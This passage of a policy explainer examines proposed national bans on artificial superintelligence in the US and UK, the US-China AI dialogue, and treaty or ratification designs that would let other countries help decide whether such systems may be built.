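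Sanders and Casar want to negotiate an end to the race. Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi on limits that include a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a narrower agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Some company leaders might accept limits that applied to everyone. The findings in the data center moratorium bill, published by the U.S. Senate, cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Such promises are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met, but they suggest that fear of rivals drives part of the race.

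Trump and Xi did agree that week to a dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes plans for regular talks and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would count. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of this limits what either country may build. The White House also said that both sides would call all AI "super intelligence", so any later agreement would need its own definition of superintelligence.

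### How far do the bills reach abroad?

The bills' sponsors expected the objection that a national ban is not enough. ControlAI's British draft would require ministers to seek a treaty that bans superintelligence worldwide, provides for inspections, and lets members put pressure on countries that don't join. Ministers would also have to hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject. They would only have to try to secure the treaty, so they could fulfil all these duties without persuading any other country.

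The draft's offences cover a project only if a substantial part of its technical, computing, operational or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. A London laboratory that planned a system at its offices and trained it on computers in Texas might therefore be guilty. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Narayan's remark about missing data centers does not settle whether British law could restrain a leading developer. A British investor who only funded a foreign laboratory would probably not be guilty.

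ControlAI's proposal would also require ministers to plan for a superintelligence built abroad, including how to keep essential services running, and to rehearse the plans at least every six months. Such plans are sensible, but rehearsing them could not show that a country would survive a hostile superintelligence.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, work with allies and measures such as export controls. The American ban would stay in force even if negotiations failed, so the bill would not satisfy critics who want an international agreement first.

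The data center moratorium would put economic pressure on other countries by banning exports of AI hardware to those without comparable laws. The bill does not specify how similar the laws must be. Read literally, the condition could exclude a country with strict safety rules but no guarantee of union jobs in data centers. The United States and nearly all other countries now lack such a set of laws, so the ban might cut off both allies and rivals. It would slow AI abroad while encouraging other countries to make their own chips.

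Sen. Bernie Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine the future of AI, according to his office. But none of these measures gives foreign voters, parliaments or governments a formal role in lifting a domestic restriction.

### How could other countries have a say?

| Remedy | What it would add | Who could block approval |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with affected states | Foreign evidence and objections before the vote | Nobody abroad |
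| Approval conditional on an international agreement | The consent of the governments most able to build superintelligence | Any government whose signature the law required |
| Ratification by many legislatures | Recorded consent from many peoples' representatives | Enough legislatures to prevent the required total |

**Consultation** is the easiest to arrange, because Congress could require it without waiting for a treaty. Foreign governments could receive the safety evidence when members of Congress did, get 90 days to respond, and have their own experts test the system. Congress would have to publish its answers before voting. Britain could help smaller countries take part, since Andy Burnham has offered other governments the expertise of its AI Security Institute (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

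Foreign testers might find a flaw that American testers had missed. A public objection from fifty governments would be embarrassing to ignore, but Congress could still ignore it, as the Espoo Convention allows its members to do. Sharing more evidence would also make leaks more likely.

**A conditional authorization** would keep the ban in force until both Congress and a treaty permitted the system. Burnham's plans for Britain's G20 presidency might eventually supply part of such a treaty. He wants agreement in 2027 on guardrails that include human control, incident reporting and independent expert checks. But the published list contains neither a ban on superintelligence nor a vote to lift one, so an agreement on those terms would not be enough.

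If Congress could approve superintelligence only after China signed a treaty, China could refuse to sign and build its own system while the American ban continued. To prevent this, the treaty would have to ban superintelligence in both countries first and require both to agree before either could build it. The treaty would also need verification, because a country that cheated would gain a lead over one that complied. If China refused any such treaty, Congress would still have to choose between keeping the ban and joining the race.

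In 2006 a US federal appeals court ruled that decisions countries had made together under the treaty protecting the ozone layer were not law that American courts could enforce. A superintelligence treaty might also let its members tighten the safety conditions later, and American courts might be unable to enforce the tighter conditions. Congress should therefore write into its own statute that breaching those conditions suspends the permission to build superintelligence.

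**Ratification by many legislatures** comes closest to the all-affected principle, but the voting rule determines who can block approval. If two-thirds of the 193 UN members had to agree, the 65 smallest, with about 1% of the world's people, could block it. If the legislatures in favour had to represent two-thirds of the world's people, China and India could block it together, because they have about 35%. Requiring both totals would protect small and large countries but make approval very unlikely.

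A very small group can also use a veto to bargain. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, held up a trade agreement between the European Union and Canada until it won further assurances. A country with a veto over superintelligence might demand money or access to the technology, and its eventual approval would then be weak evidence that building it was safe.

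The treaty banning all nuclear tests shows how long ratification can take. It opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States and China. Their failure to ratify stops a ban from starting, whereas if many legislatures had to permit superintelligence before it could be built, failure to ratify would keep a ban in place. Delay would therefore usually be safer, provided the ban already bound everyone able to build superintelligence.

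Requiring votes from more legislatures does not always add public consent. China's full National People's Congress has never voted down a bill put before it, so its approval would be good evidence that the government agreed but weak evidence of what Chinese people wanted. Excluding undemocratic countries would be worse, because it would leave out many people who would share the danger and at least one government able to build superintelligence.

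The United States could also undo any of these arrangements itself. Congress could repeal the condition, and American presidents have left treaties without Congress's approval, as Trump left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. The domestic ban should therefore be a separate statute that stays in force if the treaty ends, so that a President could not lift the ban just by withdrawing from the treaty.
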